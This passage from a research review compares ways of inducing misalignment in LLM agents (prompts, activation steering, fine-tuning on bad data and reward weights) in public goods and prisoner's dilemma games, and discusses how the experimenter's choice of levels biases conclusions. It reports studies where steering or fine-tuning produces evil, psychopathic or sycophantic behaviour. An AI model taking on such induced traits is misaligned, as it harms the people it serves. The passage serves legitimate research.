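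In the last column, the seeds could only state how they would vote. This restriction seems to have changed the seeds' own votes as well, so the test doesn't isolate persuasion, which Hsing and colleagues conclude drives the effect. Three seeds are a majority, so if they had always voted to cooperate, their teams would have cooperated every time instead of half the time.

The benefit of the extra cooperation is also unclear. The paper states that the opposing team always defected in the main experiments, so the two teams' combined score would be negative whenever the seeded team also defected. But it reports a combined score of 0 for teams that cooperated half the time.

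Seed agents can lower cooperation as well as raise it. In a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, one seed trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation from 62% to 13%. When Hsing and colleagues removed a cooperative seed from successful Qwen teams, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the 25% in teams that had never had one. Cooperation thus depended on which agents had been present earlier as well as on the current share of seed agents.

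The effect of a given share also depends on group size and on who hears whom. In teams of ten, one seed raised cooperation from about 40% to at least 98% in both test scenarios. In teams of five, where one seed is a larger share, it raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in one scenario but only from 32% to 36% in the other. All members of a team hear the seed's arguments, so the number of seeds may matter more than their share.

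In a second simulation, 100 agents traded in pairs. Trades between neutral agents succeeded 34.8% of the time without seeds, and 34.5%, 30.2% and 38.2% of the time when seeds made up 20%, 40% and 50% of the population. A clear benefit appeared only at 50% and only late in the run, when 55.3% of these trades succeeded, compared with 17.9% without seeds.

### When prevalence can stand in for intensity

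Changing half the agents fully has the same effect on the group's outcome as changing all of them by half if each agent's behaviour changes linearly with its setting, agents don't react to one another, and the outcome depends only on the sum of their behaviour. In the public goods game, four agents that each contribute half a unit produce the same total payoff as two that contribute a full unit and two that contribute nothing. But each agent receives 1.3 in the first case, while in the second the contributors receive 0.8 and the non-contributors 1.8.

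A majority vote violates the last condition. If five agents each vote to cooperate 40% of the time, independently of one another, the team cooperates in about 32% of rounds. If two always vote to cooperate and three never do, the average rate is still 40%, but the team never cooperates.

When agents influence one another, the average may still be a useful guide. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) showed an agent five responses from its peers, some of which came from agents prompted to strongly endorse or reject a value. The agent's own value score, from 0 to 10, rose roughly linearly with the average score of its peers. The slope, averaged over 56 values, ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If one peer's score rises by 10 points, the average rises by 2 and the agent's score by about 0.6 to 1.2. If the relationship is linear, raising all five peers' scores by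 2 points each would have the same effect.

Liu and colleagues didn't test that case, because their altered peers all held extreme positions. They also found that peers who expressed similar values in more varied ways had a stronger effect, even when the average was about the same. They scored the agents' answers to questions about values rather than their moves in a game.

An experimenter can test whether prevalence can stand in for intensity by running one population in which every agent has half the full effective setting and another in which half the agents have the full setting and the rest have none. If the two populations give similar outcomes in every version of the game, the substitution works for those games. The experimenter should check individual agents first, because a lever's middle setting may make some copies fully selfish and leave others unchanged, in which case both populations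 are mixtures of selfish and unchanged agents.

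## Putting different levers on one scale

Suppose an experimenter has four agents. The first is a language model whose prompt calls it "moderately selfish". The second is steered away from altruism with a coefficient of −2, the third was fine-tuned on data that is 10% bad, and the fourth is a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a share s = 0.6 of its own reward. These settings don't show which agent is the most misaligned. To rank the agents, the experimenter needs a measure that every lever changes and that means the same thing for each. Candidates include the activity inside the model, the odds of a particular answer, and the payoffs at which an agent changes its move in a game.

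### Projecting activations onto a direction

Steering pushes a model's activations along a direction, and a researcher can measure how far a prompt moves them along the same direction by the change in their projection. To calculate a projection, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. With the two-number altruism direction used earlier, (2, 0), an activation of (6, 8) has a projection of 12. Steering with a coefficient of 1 turns the activation into (8, 8) and raises the projection to 16, and each further unit adds another 4. A prompt that raised the projection from 12 to 20 would match a coefficient of 2.

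Sun and Zhang measured projections in their games but did not convert them into coefficients. Altruistic prompts produced clearly higher projections than no prompt, while selfish prompts produced about the same projections as no prompt. The projection can therefore rank degrees of altruism, but not the degrees of selfishness that a study of misalignment needs to rank.

Prompts also act on a model less evenly than ordinary steering, which adds the same amount at every word. In *Steer Like the LLM*, prompts for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. At the layer where it was applied, steering left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, although the gap narrowed in later layers. Two interventions can therefore have the same average projection but quite different effects.

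The closest comparison for fine-tuning comes from Nadaf, who tested a fine-tuned model and a steered one on the same questions. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The model fine-tuned on bad data gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Nadaf then steered the original model along the persona directions found before fine-tuning. As the steering strength increased, the rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while steering equally strongly in a random direction produced no misalignment. The fine-tuned model's rate is about a third of the way from 19.8% to 45.4%, the rates at the two highest strengths.

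The two models may still differ internally at that point. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the fine-tuned model as it generated text, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may come from other directions, or the removal may have been too weak.

Projections cannot include reward weights, because a reinforcement-learning agent has a different network and no counterpart to the language model's altruism direction.

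### Adding levers in log-odds

Researchers can instead compare how much each lever changes the odds of an answer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability:

| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The first 2-unit step adds 10 percentage points, and each of the others adds 38. A lever that raises cooperation from 2% to 12% is therefore as strong on this scale as one that raises it from 12% to 50%.

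Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts and steering add up in log-odds. In their account, a language model has a degree of belief that a certain persona applies. Steering changes the starting belief, and examples in the prompt supply evidence. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the reward formulas, their equation is

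log-odds of an answer that fits the persona = a × m + b + c × N^(1 − d)

Here m is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples in the prompt and b is the starting log-odds. The researchers fit a, b, c and d to the data. A positive d means each additional example has less effect than the one before.

The researchers tested the equation on five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The model saw up to 128 earlier answers that matched the persona, then read a statement and answered yes or no to whether it would say such a thing. The researchers fitted the equation to the answers at most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the answers at the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

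The equation gives a conversion rate between the two levers. With invented values of a = 1, b = −4, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. The model then needs 16 examples to reach 50% without steering, 9 with a steering coefficient of 1, and 4 with a coefficient of 2. The first unit of steering replaces seven examples and the second replaces five, so the conversion rate isn't constant even if the formula fits perfectly.

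The main results cover models of about 8 billion parameters answering yes/no questions about personas. Further tests gave similar correlations for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98) and for a task with three possible labels (0.96), but none of the tests involved a game. The equation describes averages over 100 sets of examples rather than the response to any one prompt. It also fails at large coefficients, where the probabilities drift back towards 50%.

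A bigger gap for simulations is that Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, while most value prompts state an intensity, such as "very selfish". An experimenter could measure how far that phrase shifts the log-odds and look up the steering coefficient that shifts them equally. It is untested whether the effects of the phrase and the coefficient would then add up, as those of examples and steering do.

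In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put fine-tuning on a log-odds scale too. They multiplied learned weight changes and steering directions by a range of factors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared the probability of an answer that shows a trait with that of an opposite answer. For both levers, the log-odds changed roughly linearly for factors near zero and then flattened. Their formula explained over 95% of the variation in most cases, but it has up to nine adjustable numbers, so this fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for untested settings would be. The factor rescales the weight changes from a finished round of fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much a given share of bad training data would change the log-odds.

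Some settings of one lever may have no equivalent on another. In a psychopathy test, unmodified Gemma scored 50%. Xu and colleagues raised the score to 99–100% by changing the model's weights and to 97–99% with steering directions trained for the purpose. A steering direction calculated in the usual way raised it to only 53%.

Log-odds also mix an agent's values with how consistently it acts on them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate the two with a choice rule. In its simplest form, for an agent that either contributes its whole unit or keeps it, the rule is

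log-odds of contributing = β × (gain in the agent's mixed reward from contributing)

The precision β is zero for an agent that chooses at random and high for one that nearly always takes the better option. In the four-player pool with a multiplier of 1.6, the gain from contributing is 0.4 − s. An agent with s = 0.5 and β = 40 has log-odds of contributing of −4, and so does a purely selfish agent (s = 1) with β = 6.7. Both contribute 2% of the time, although the first gives the other players half the weight in its reward and the second gives them none.

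### The multiplier at which an agent switches

When an agent contributes half the time, its gain from contributing is zero, whatever its precision β. In the four-player pool, the gain is zero when s equals k / 4. An experimenter can therefore raise the multiplier k until the agent contributes in half of its games, then divide that k by 4. The result is the agent's implied self-interest. This method works for any agent that can play the game, including one trained with reward weights.

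Multipliers from 1 to 4 correspond to values of s from 0.25 to 1. At s = 0.25, the agent counts every player equally. An agent that starts contributing only at k = 5 has an implied self-interest of s = 1.25, so it will give up some of its own payoff to keep the others' payoffs low.

The numbers in this example are invented. An unmodified language model has s = 0.9 and β = 10. A prompt lowers its s to 0.6. In a second copy, steering leaves s at 0.9 but adds 3 to the log-odds of contributing, in the way that the equation from Bigelow and colleagues suggests. The log-odds are then

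prompted agent: 10 × (k/4 − 0.6)

steered agent: 10 × (k/4 − 0.9) + 3

These are equal at every multiplier, so the pool shows no difference between the agents. The second game is the same pool with every payoff doubled.

| Multiplier k | Both agents, original payoffs | Prompted agent, doubled payoffs | Steered agent, doubled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 27% | 12% | 1% |
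| 2.4 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2.8 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 3.2 | 88% | 98% | 73% |
| Implied self-interest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The match no longer holds when the payoffs are doubled. The first part of each formula doubles, but the 3 that steering adds stays the same, so it offsets only half as much selfishness. The steered agent therefore switches at k = 3.0 instead of 2.4. A reward weight doesn't have this problem because it multiplies the payoffs.

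This result assumes that β stays the same when the stakes rise. An agent that instead judged each payoff relative to the stakes would switch at the same multiplier in both games. Han and colleagues found that rescaling penalties can reverse the effect of a prompt, which suggests that real language models behave less regularly than either assumption implies.

When the number of players changes, an agent's s and its weight on each other player can't both stay the same. An agent with s = 0.6 that moved from a group of four to a group of two would switch at k = 1.2 if s stayed fixed, but at about k = 1.64 if its weight on each other player stayed fixed. A reward formula specifies which of the two is fixed, but a steering coefficient or a prompt that says "care somewhat about the others" doesn't.

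Abels and colleagues tested how well models follow prompted preferences across real games. They gave 24 preference profiles, written in ordinary language, to three models of about 30 billion parameters each for three two-player games: a public goods game, a game in which players lost part of their money if they contributed too little, and a game in which they harvested a shared resource. The prompt stated the rule the other player followed, so the model did not have to guess what its partner would do. The researchers then estimated each agent's preferences together with its precision, planning and rate of random choices.

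Extreme prompts landed near the ends of the scale. The altruism weight, which equals 1 − s when only the two players' payoffs matter, averaged 0.05 for prompts that asked for complete selfishness and 0.93 for those that asked for complete altruism. Some intermediate levels were much harder to tell apart. Prompts meant to give money a third or a half of the total weight, with the rest on equality or the environment, produced average weights of 0.47 and 0.48. A prompt to care only about the environment produced weights of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 in the three games.

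When the models were given no profile, their altruism weight was close to zero in every game but about 0.5 in standard one-off tests, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. The same models therefore had an implied self-interest close to 1 in the games and about 0.5 in the tests. An experimenter who used simple allocation questions to match a prompt to a reward weight could be badly wrong about how the prompted agent would play. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so a second game is a better check on the match than a questionnaire.

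### Matching at equal coherence

Two levers can produce nearly the same trait score even when one makes the model much less intelligible. For misaligned behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak report an average trait score of 69.4 out of 100 with prompting and 71.3 with steering. But across all 50 behaviours, steering made the responses less coherent and lowered their average relevance to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting.

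A stricter match holds coherence constant. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) formalizes this for steering that undoes a malicious prompt. The steered model's trait score must be close to that of a model with a good prompt, and its coherence can be lower by no more than a set tolerance.

*Steer Like the LLM* applies this idea by adjusting the steering coefficient until average coherence is just above and just below a target, then estimating the trait score at the target. The two targets were a coherence of 80 out of 100 and the prompted model's coherence. The scores below are averages for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour.

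| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary steering at the prompt's coherence | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Ordinary steering at a coherence of 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Steering trained to imitate the prompt, at the prompt's coherence | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Ordinary steering here means adding the difference between average activations at one layer. It produced less than half of the prompt's trait score in all three models at the prompt's level of coherence. In Qwen, it exceeded the prompt's score at a coherence of 80, so someone comparing only trait scores could have found a match there. A milder prompt might have a steering equivalent that matches it on both trait score and coherence.

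The steering in the last row acts at every layer and varies its strength from word to word. A version with constant strength at every layer did nearly as well, and did better in the smallest model. To reach the prompt's score, the number of layers and the training seem to matter more than the variation between words.

An experimenter also has to check coherence separately on each side of zero. Across two models and six personas, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering brought out a persona than when it moved the model towards neutral behaviour. The same limit on coherence loss may therefore allow strong steering away from a trait but only weak steering towards it.

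### When a loss of competence looks like misalignment

An agent can write coherent text without understanding the game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared 41 models in six games. Small models such as Qwen3-4B took 9.5 to 10 units from a shared resource, which looks like greed. But in a game where the group had to raise money to avert a disaster, they gave 8.7 to 9.8 units a round when a fair share was 1.25, which looks like extreme generosity. They seem to have chosen large numbers in both games regardless of the rules.

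A lever can create the same problem in a model that started out competent. Suppose steering leaves a group-minded agent's values unchanged but makes it choose at random in 30% of its games. In the four-player pool with a multiplier of 1.6, its contribution rate falls from 100% to 85%, and the group earns less. A slight increase in selfishness could have the same effect.

Testing agents at two extra multipliers separates these explanations. Selfish and group-minded agents both keep their units at k = 0.8 and contribute them at k = 4.8, but an agent that makes mistakes will get some of these easy cases wrong.

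| Agent | k = 0.8 | k = 1.6 | k = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (s = 1) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Group-minded (s = 0.25) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish, random in 30% of games | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Group-minded, random in 30% of games | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Always random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The easy cases also let the experimenter correct the rate in the case that matters. If ε is the share of random choices, then

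observed rate = (1 − ε) × intended rate + ε / 2

A contribution rate of 15% at k = 0.8 gives ε = 0.3. If the same agent contributes 36% of the time at k = 1.6, its intended rate is (0.36 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 30%.

Errors can be systematic. If the harness records unreadable answers as keeping the unit, those answers lower the contribution rate at k = 4.8 but leave it at zero at k = 0.8. A very competitive agent, with s above 1.2, would also refuse to contribute at k = 4.8. Asking a separate copy of the agent to work out the payoffs helps distinguish competitiveness from confusion.

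Xu and colleagues offer another check, which tracks the preference between two opposite answers separately from their total probability. Suppose a model gives "contribute" a probability of 0.60 and "keep" a probability of 0.20, and stronger steering lowers these to 0.15 and 0.05. The preference is still three to one, but the chance of a valid answer has dropped from 80% to 20%. This check works well when a game has only two valid moves. In open-ended writing, it would count a sensible third answer as a failure.

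Fine-tuned agents need the competence check as much as steered ones do, because persona-model collapse can make their play erratic even when they pass knowledge tests. The experimenter should run the easy cases at every level of each lever, since the error rate may rise with the level.

### Direct comparisons between pairs of levers

Prompting and steering are the best-studied pair, followed by fine-tuning and steering. But the comparisons of fine-tuning and steering use a finished fine-tuned model or a rescaled weight change rather than different shares of bad data. *Steer Like the LLM* compares prompting and fine-tuning on a test of 500 concepts that a response should express. With Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.73 out of 2, fine-tuning 0.71 and the best steering method 0.87. These scores show how well each method works, but not what dose of one equals a given dose of another.

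No published study appears to have put language models in the same game as reinforcement-learning agents trained at several reward weights and matched the settings of one to the other. Two studies come close by expressing language models' choices as preference weights. Abels and colleagues did this for prompted models, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* did it for GPT-4o fine-tuned towards a stated utility function.

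| Pair of levers | Compared directly? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | Yes | Log-odds (Bigelow and colleagues), trait scores (Bas and Novak), equal coherence (*Steer Like the LLM*) |
| Fine-tuning and steering | Yes, but not by share of bad data | Misalignment rates (Nadaf), log-odds (Xu and colleagues) |
| Prompt and fine-tuning | Only in overall performance | Concept scores (*Steer Like the LLM*) |
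| Reward weight and prompt | No | Weights inferred from prompted agents (Abels and colleagues) |
| Reward weight and fine-tuning | No | Weights inferred from fine-tuned agents (*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*) |
| Reward weight and steering | No | None |

A conversion between two levers may also fail when an experimenter uses both on the same agent. In the GPT-4o study, agents set prices in a two-firm market under either a prompt that nudged them towards collusion or one that stressed competition. Switching between the prompts changed prices most in unmodified GPT-4o, less in the version fine-tuned to be self-interested and least in the version fine-tuned to be moral. An experimenter who combines prompts with fine-tuning would therefore have to recalibrate the prompts for each fine-tuned version.

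## How the choice of levels decides whether alignment or the game matters more

Even if every factor were measured on one scale, whether alignment appeared to matter more than game structure would depend on how much the experimenter varied each. A large change in the agents will usually have more effect than a small change in the rules, and vice versa. In a game with a switch point, choosing slightly different levels can reverse the conclusion.

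### Four experiments on one game

Suppose an experimenter runs the four-player public goods game with the multiplier k at 1.2 or 2.0. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and contributes when s is below k / 4, which is 0.3 when k is 1.2 and 0.5 when k is 2.0. The experimenter tests each value of k with each of two levels of s and measures the average contribution.

| Levels of s | Contributions at k = 1.2 | Contributions at k = 2.0 | Main effect of s | Main effect of k |
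|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game and the way agents choose are the same in all four experiments, and only the levels of s differ. With s at 0.6 and 0.2, alignment explains all the variation in the outcome, because one level is above both thresholds and the other is below both. With s at 0.45 and 0.35, the game explains all of it, because both levels lie between the thresholds. With s at 0.4 and 0.2, the main effects are equal and the two factors interact, since lowering s adds a full unit at k = 1.2 and nothing at k = 2.0. With s at 0.9 and 0.6, neither factor has any effect.

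The levels of k matter just as much. If the experimenter keeps s at 0.4 and 0.2 but lowers the higher multiplier from 2.0 to 1.5, the thresholds become 0.3 and 0.375, and alignment explains all the variation in outcomes.

The choice of outcome also affects the comparison between alignment and the game. If we measure the average payoff in the first row instead of the contribution, selfish agents earn 1.0 at either multiplier, while the others earn 1.2 at the lower one and 2.0 at the higher one. The main effect of s is now 0.6 and that of k is 0.4, because a contributed unit is worth more when k is higher.

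Results with trained agents also depend on the range of levels chosen. In the harvesting game that Willis and colleagues tested, the group's reward jumped between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, so an experiment comparing 0.29 with 0.25 would have found no gain. Likewise, comparing groups of two and four selfish agents would miss the collapse that occurs in larger groups.

### The payoff-scaling study

The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Han and colleagues has enough levels to show this problem in language models. Five models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves. The researchers crossed ten payoff scales, five prompt languages and four pairings of cooperative and selfish personas, and ran each combination ten times per model. This gave 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

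Rescaling the penalties doesn't change the incentives, so an agent that cared only about the penalties would play the same way at every scale, but none of the five models did. The table gives cooperation rates in percent. The persona effect is the rate under "You are cooperative" minus the rate under "You are selfish", in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest rate across scales | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other eight scales |
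|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 and 45 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 and 68 | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 and 87 | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 and 49 | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 and 91 | −44 | −30 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may read "cooperative" as cooperating with the police rather than the other suspect. Whatever the reason, the persona is a doubtful way to vary alignment in these two models, and a large persona effect isn't necessarily due to selfishness.

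A calculation from the study's results shows that an experimenter who tested Grok at only two payoff scales could have reached any of three conclusions.

| Payoff scales compared | Effect of the larger scale | Average persona effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 2 | +64 points | −31 points |
| 0.1 and 0.25 | +38 points | −35 points |
| 2 and 10 | −3 points | −19 points |

In the first row, the payoffs matter twice as much as the persona. In the second, the two matter about equally, and in the third, the persona matters about six times as much as the payoffs. A larger step between levels doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Multiplying the penalties by 2.5 in the second row changed cooperation far more than multiplying them by five did in the third.

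The result also differed between prompt languages. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 86 points across the scales in English but by 38 in Chinese. The Chinese prompt listed penalties while telling agents to maximise a reward, so the language itself may not have caused the difference.

The study never changed the relative gain from defecting, which is the part of the game that should matter to a payoff-maximising agent. Its results are therefore evidence about how models react to the numbers in a prompt, not to stronger or weaker incentives.

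### Levels chosen in recent experiments

Several recent experiments cross a setting similar to alignment with a feature of the game, including *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Others vary only one of the two. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) changed the agents' instructions in a two-player public goods game but kept the multiplier fixed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* changed the multiplier in a three-player public goods game but had no alignment setting.

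| Experiment | Levels on the agents' side | Levels on the game's side |
|---|---|---|
| Manoranjan and Gaikwad | Stakeholder persona absent or present | Payoff table hidden or visible |
| Huynh and colleagues | Neutral prompt, or one saying only the agent's own cash matters | Risk of disaster 0%, 10% or 90% |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | All selfish, half and half, or all altruistic | Resource growth rate 0.2 or 0.6 |
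| Hu and colleagues | 0%, 10% or 20% always-contributing bots | Contributions public or anonymous, end of game known or not |
| *The AI in the Mirror* | Neutral prompt, or "Prioritize collective welfare" | Multiplier 1.6 only |
| *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* | None | Multiplier 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 |

The game levels differ greatly in how demanding they are. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed unit returns 0.8 to its giver, so an agent should contribute if it values the other player's payoff at more than a quarter of its own. With three players, multipliers of 1.1 and 2.9 put the switch point at s = 0.37 and s = 0.97. These points span nearly the whole range from an agent that counts everyone equally to a purely selfish one.

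Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment resembles the pool with s at 0.4 and 0.2. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, it was an equilibrium for everyone to make the polluting or passive choice, but not for everyone to make the green one. Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of runs when it was given the payoffs and had no persona, and in almost none under the other three conditions. Removing the persona or showing the payoffs had almost no effect alone, although each has a main effect of about 45 percentage points. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas determine the outcome "independent of the underlying incentive structure", but this large interaction means that the persona's effect depends on what agents know about their incentives.

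Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in those 12 scenarios. As with s at 0.9 and 0.6, this result can't show whether the two models ignore both factors or would respond to stronger levels. In the other 41 scenarios, the green outcome was the equilibrium, so a model that understood the payoffs and maximised its own should have done well. Yet showing the payoffs to Qwen2.5-32B without a persona cut its success from 96% to 17%. The table listed payoffs for 16 outcomes, which the researchers acknowledge may be more than the models can process.

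Huynh and colleagues chose their game levels around a known point where the group's best strategy changes. Six players hold 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and by just reaching the target when p is above it. In the main sweep, they tested 11 values of p from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every value above 0, and four of the five contributed even when p was 0.

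In that sweep, the game seemed to matter little, even though the researchers varied it across its full range. But when the prompt said that only its own cash mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. For most of the other models, the instruction reduced contributions at zero risk but did not make them track the risk. So for at least one model, the stated goal determined whether changing the game had an effect.

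In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which used other games, unmodified GPT-4o's choices also stayed much the same when the payoffs within each game changed.

### Why standardised effect sizes don't remove the problem

Researchers often compare unlike factors by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, or by reporting the share of the outcome's variance that each factor explains. Both methods make outcomes in different units comparable, but neither corrects for how far the experimenter moved each factor. Alignment explains 100%, 0% and a third of the variance in the first three pool experiments. In the fourth, the share is undefined because the outcome doesn't vary.

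The problem arises even without switch points. Suppose alignment and the game have straight-line effects of equal size, so that each explains half the variance. If the experimenter doubles the distance between the two levels of alignment, its effect doubles and the variance it explains quadruples. Alignment now explains 80% of the variance and the game 20%, although the agents and the rules work the same way as before.

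The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on the rest of the sample. In *The Role of Social Learning*, the choice among seven language models explained 6% of the variance in how long a community survived when the shared resource grew slowly, and 28% when it grew quickly. The mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2% in each environment. But the difference between altruistic and selfish agents was weakly imposed, because each agent started with a short norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and could revise it as the game went on. With a stronger or more lasting instruction, the mix might have explained more.

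In the payoff-scaling study, the scale explained 5.8% of the variance between conditions, and its interaction with the model explained 17.9%. When Han and colleagues removed Grok, the share for scale fell to 0.9% and was no longer statistically significant. Each remaining model still responded to scale, but in different directions, so the effects largely cancelled out. The persona had an effect of up to 91 points in Qwen, but it has no share in this analysis because the researchers averaged over personas before dividing up the variance.

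Biologists have had the same argument about heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's objection that this share depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population. A different mix gives a different share, even if every genotype responds to every environment as before.

### Choosing the levels

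A pilot study should first locate the switch points by moving each factor, whether a game factor or an alignment lever, in coarse steps over a wide range. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents kept collaborating while the difference in how they valued the outcome was small, then switched suddenly to selfish play as it grew. Testing only two levels on the same side of that switch would have suggested that this game factor doesn't matter. The final results should exclude the pilot runs, because levels chosen for their large effect in those runs will tend to overstate the effect.

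The experimenter should then space the levels by effective setting. Suppose a pilot finds that steering coefficients of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give an implied self-interest of 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30 (the numbers are invented). These evenly spaced coefficients leave a wide gap between 0.85 and 0.50. Replacing the coefficient of 1 with about 1.4 would give roughly 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Willis and colleagues spaced their reward weights by the ratio of an agent's own reward to another agent's, because their agents typically choose between taking a benefit and leaving it for someone else.

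Each factor needs at least three levels, and preferably four. In the pool, testing s at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would locate the switch between 0.2 and 0.4 when k is 1.2, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when k is 2.0. More levels can narrow those ranges. Some levels should still be far from the switch, because if they were all close to it, the factor would seem to have a larger effect than it does over most of its range.

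With enough levels, the experimenter can report the response surface, meaning the outcome at every combination of the two factors. For the pool, the contributions are:

| s | k = 1.2 | k = 2.0 | k = 2.8 | k = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four experiments used two rows and the first two columns of this table. The boundary between zeros and ones follows s = k / 4, so lowering s by 0.1 offsets a fall of 0.4 in the multiplier. That ratio doesn't depend on which levels the experimenter picked. For language models the cells would hold cooperation rates, and the boundary might be curved, in which case the ratio would vary along it. *The Role of Social Learning* maps results this way for its rule-based agents, with 100 runs for each combination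 of punishment strength and resource growth, though neither factor changes how aligned the agents are.

Measuring a full surface takes many runs, but they can be cheap when the games are short. In the payoff-scaling study, 2,000 games cost $3.68 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 with Grok.

### What a realistic range would mean

Which factor matters more in practice depends on how much each one varies where people use the agents, so an exchange rate between the two isn't enough to tell. If the agents' self-interest runs only from 0.5 to 0.6 while multipliers run from 1.2 to 2.8, the game accounts for almost all the difference in outcomes. If self-interest runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and multipliers only from 1.9 to 2.1, self-interest accounts for most of it.

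Some game factors have natural limits. A risk lies between 0 and 1, and the pool is a dilemma only when k is between 1 and the number of players. Someone planning a particular system may also know how many agents it will have and what they stand to gain. The payoff scale has no natural limit, and Han and colleagues could have stopped at 10 as reasonably as at 1,000.

For alignment, a realistic range depends on the question. It could cover ordinary differences between commercial models, faults that testing might miss, or deliberate fine-tuning to do harm, and these would give very different spreads. No published survey appears to have measured the distribution of effective settings for any of them. There is also no common unit for comparing a steering coefficient, a share of bad data and a phrase such as "very selfish".

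Using the whole possible range of both factors isn't neutral either. In the four-player pool, s and k / 4 can both range from 0.25 to 1, and the two factors matter equally only if every value is assumed to be equally likely. The delegation-game sweep likewise varied each measure from 0 to 1, although a change of 0.1 in alignment may be more or less common than a change of 0.1 in capability.

A researcher can avoid these difficulties by stating the levels as part of the finding, for instance by reporting that lowering s from 0.4 to 0.2 had the same average effect as raising k from 1.2 to 2.0. The general claim that alignment matters more than the game needs far more evidence. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about why a collective outcome occurs should still hold when researchers change how the simulation describes the agents, stores their memories, organises their interactions and measures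 the result.
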